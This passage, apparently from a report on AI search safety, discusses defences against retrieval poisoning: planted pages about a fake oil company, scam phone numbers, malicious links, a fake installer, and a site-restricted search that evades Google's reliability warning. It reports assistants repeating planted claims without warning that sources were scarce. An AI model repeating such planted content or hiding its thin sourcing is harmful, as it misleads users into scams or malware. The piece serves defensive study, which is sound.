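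*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (2026) describes two other approaches. AstuteRAG weighs retrieved documents against what the model learned in training. This should help with familiar facts but not with a product missing from the training data. RevPRAG looks for abnormal activity inside the model while it processes a poisoned document. In principle this could work with a single page, but a lie about an unknown product may not produce the same activity as a document that contradicts the model's training.

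### Admitting that there is only one source

In mid-2026, ProPublica reporters came across the website of Brownsville Energy Storage Terminals, which described an oil-storage company with more than 850 employees and six hubs worldwide. Google's AI Overview repeated the description, and another overview named the company as a notable winner of an industry award. A company with that name was legally registered, but almost everything on the website appeared to be invented.

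The reporters became suspicious of the company without needing a second article about it. They couldn't find its executives anywhere else, and its Texas phone numbers also appeared in listings for a baklava caterer, a taxi service and a doctor's office. The company's site was less than a year old, and its code contained a leftover message from an AI website builder.

An assistant could make several of these checks itself. It could also have told readers that its description came entirely from the company's own recently created website, which was what they most needed to know. That statement would have been accurate even if the company had been real.

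Google told ProPublica that there might not be high-quality information for such uncommon searches and that it uses these examples to improve its systems. Its overview had therefore answered a question in a data void without warning that good sources were scarce. In the 56-void experiment, most answers that used a planted page also carried no warning, and asking sceptical questions helped only modestly.

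Declining to answer would give stronger protection, but the assistant has to recognize when to decline. ChatGPT usually did so while the 56 data voids were empty, but a planted page supplies the missing evidence. An assistant therefore needs to check both whether it has evidence and who published it.

### Extra checks for commands, links and phone numbers

Some answers need stricter rules because a mistake can make someone lose money or control of their computer. Qian and colleagues propose that assistants find an authoritative source and independent confirmation for high-stakes claims, and ask the user before taking any action with serious consequences. For the Quorvane connector, an assistant would have to find the name in Microsoft's own documentation before giving installation steps. Qian and colleagues did not test these rules in their experiment.

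An assistant can look up phone numbers in a database instead of reading web pages. An expert quoted in Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* (2026) argues that Google already has more reliable sources for them in Google Maps and the Knowledge Graph, its store of facts about companies and other subjects. If the database has no number for Swiggy, the assistant can say that it found no verified number. Using a database protects callers only if scammers can't change it, and the assistant will sometimes miss a genuine number that nobody has entered.

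Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, tested an AI agent that checks the links in an assistant's answers. The agent uses one tool to examine the content and another to judge web addresses by their features, then adds warnings about anything that looks dangerous. It dealt with about 83% of the high-risk answers, far more than instructing a model to be careful did.

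But the checker also labelled 34.42% of harmless web addresses as malicious. In Netcraft's 2026 test of login questions, about 58 of the 20,706 links that assistants gave were malicious. If the checker mislabelled harmless links at the same rate there, it would flag roughly 7,100 of them. Even if it caught all 58 malicious links, users would see more than 120 false alarms for each correct warning, and many would probably learn to ignore the warnings.

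The checker can work even when there is only one source, because it evaluates each web address separately. It would be weaker against a false phone number in a PDF on a university's website, because the address is genuine.

### Google's vanishing warnings

Google has used three kinds of warning banner for searches with poor results: one for results that may be unreliable, one for when nothing matches the search well, and one for results that are changing quickly. About 1% of the searches that Robertson and colleagues tested produced a banner, and 98% to 99% of those banners were about poor matches. The reliability warning, which would have helped most against planted pages, was very rare even before it disappeared in 2024.

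The warning was also inconsistent. Of 301 searches that showed it in October 2023, 154 no longer did the following March, while 74 others had gained it. In June 2024 the researchers repeated the 301 searches 73 times, about four and a half hours apart. On average, 3.2% of the searches with a warning had lost it by the next round, even when the results were very similar. The set of searches with the warning changed every round.

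The researchers also found that Google never showed the reliability warning when people restricted a search to one website, even one with the lowest possible quality score. Someone could use such a search to send people into a data void without triggering the warning.

Showing the warning more consistently need not mean that users see it often. The model that Robertson and colleagues trained flagged between 0.44% and 1.16% of the searches they had collected from social media posts, though the rate for ordinary searches may differ. They also mention research suggesting that a warning about a source's unknown reputation can slightly reduce trust in accurate sources, which would hurt honest newcomers.

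A warning above Google's results does not help someone who reads only an assistant's answer. Alyukov and colleagues therefore suggest that search engines pass such warnings on to chatbots. In their test, 30 answers cited a Pravda site without using it to support a false claim. Two-thirds of these described the claim as unverified or linked it to known disinformation, but the other third presented the site as one side of "conflicting reports". That wording can make a propaganda site look like a legitimate participant in a dispute. Li and Aral's experiment suggests that clearer signals would affect readers' trust, since people trusted answers less when highlighting showed missing or conflicting support.

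### Protection that does not depend on the answer

Labels on shared conversations and other user-made pages address a different problem, because visitors often reach these pages through an advertisement and never ask an assistant. The fake Claude download page infected visitors despite a notice that its content was unverified. A label would be harder to miss if it appeared beside the download button or command. An AI company could also stop user-made pages from offering downloads, though this would inconvenience people who share legitimate programs.

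An employer can block harmful actions on the computer itself. If employees may install software only from an approved catalogue, the attacker's instructions for the Quorvane connector fail even if both the assistant and the employee believe them. This works however few reliable pages there are about the connector, but employees have to wait for someone to approve new software. Rules on installing programs also need to cover commands that people paste, since Apple's Gatekeeper did not inspect the pasted command in the disk-space attack.

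No such control can block a phone call. A customer can check a number in the company's app, or on its website if they open it from a saved bookmark or known address rather than a link in the answer. Bank customers can also use the number on the back of their card. These checks help because the scammer did not supply the source. They are less useful when the company's own information is faulty. Marcia Hannon's tickets, for example, listed a number that did not work.

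### What stricter rules cost honest sites

An assistant could refuse to repeat any claim that has only one independent source. This would block planted claims, but if most obscure pages are honest, most of the answers withheld would be honest too. In an invented example where 50 of 1,000 such claims are planted, the rule would block those 50 but also withhold 950 honest answers.

Attackers may also find the two-source rule easier to meet than honest publishers do. The Fudan researchers bought posts on five sites for $14. A village museum that publishes its opening hours on its own website has no reason to pay another site to repeat them. Unless the assistant can recognize coordinated posts, the rule may lead it to accept claims from the vendor's client and reject the museum's hours.

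Rules against new websites have a similar drawback. In the 56-void experiment, none of the planted pages on unreported new sites appeared in any answer. The assistants had no obvious way to detect that those pages were false, so a real business with a new website might have been left out too. The burden would also fall more heavily on small brands, regional banks and people who search in languages with few news outlets.

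An assistant can reduce these drawbacks by matching its rules to the risk. It can report the museum's opening hours and say that they come from the museum's website, but require stronger evidence for a command, a download, a payment link or a bank's phone number. Warning users that an answer has only one source, instead of refusing to give it, lets them still get information from honest sources.

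New subjects remain difficult even with this approach. When OpenClaw took its third name in early 2026, people wanted to install it immediately, and the fake installer appeared within days. An assistant that waited for several independent sites to confirm the download might have avoided the fake, but it would also have delayed people who wanted the genuine software.
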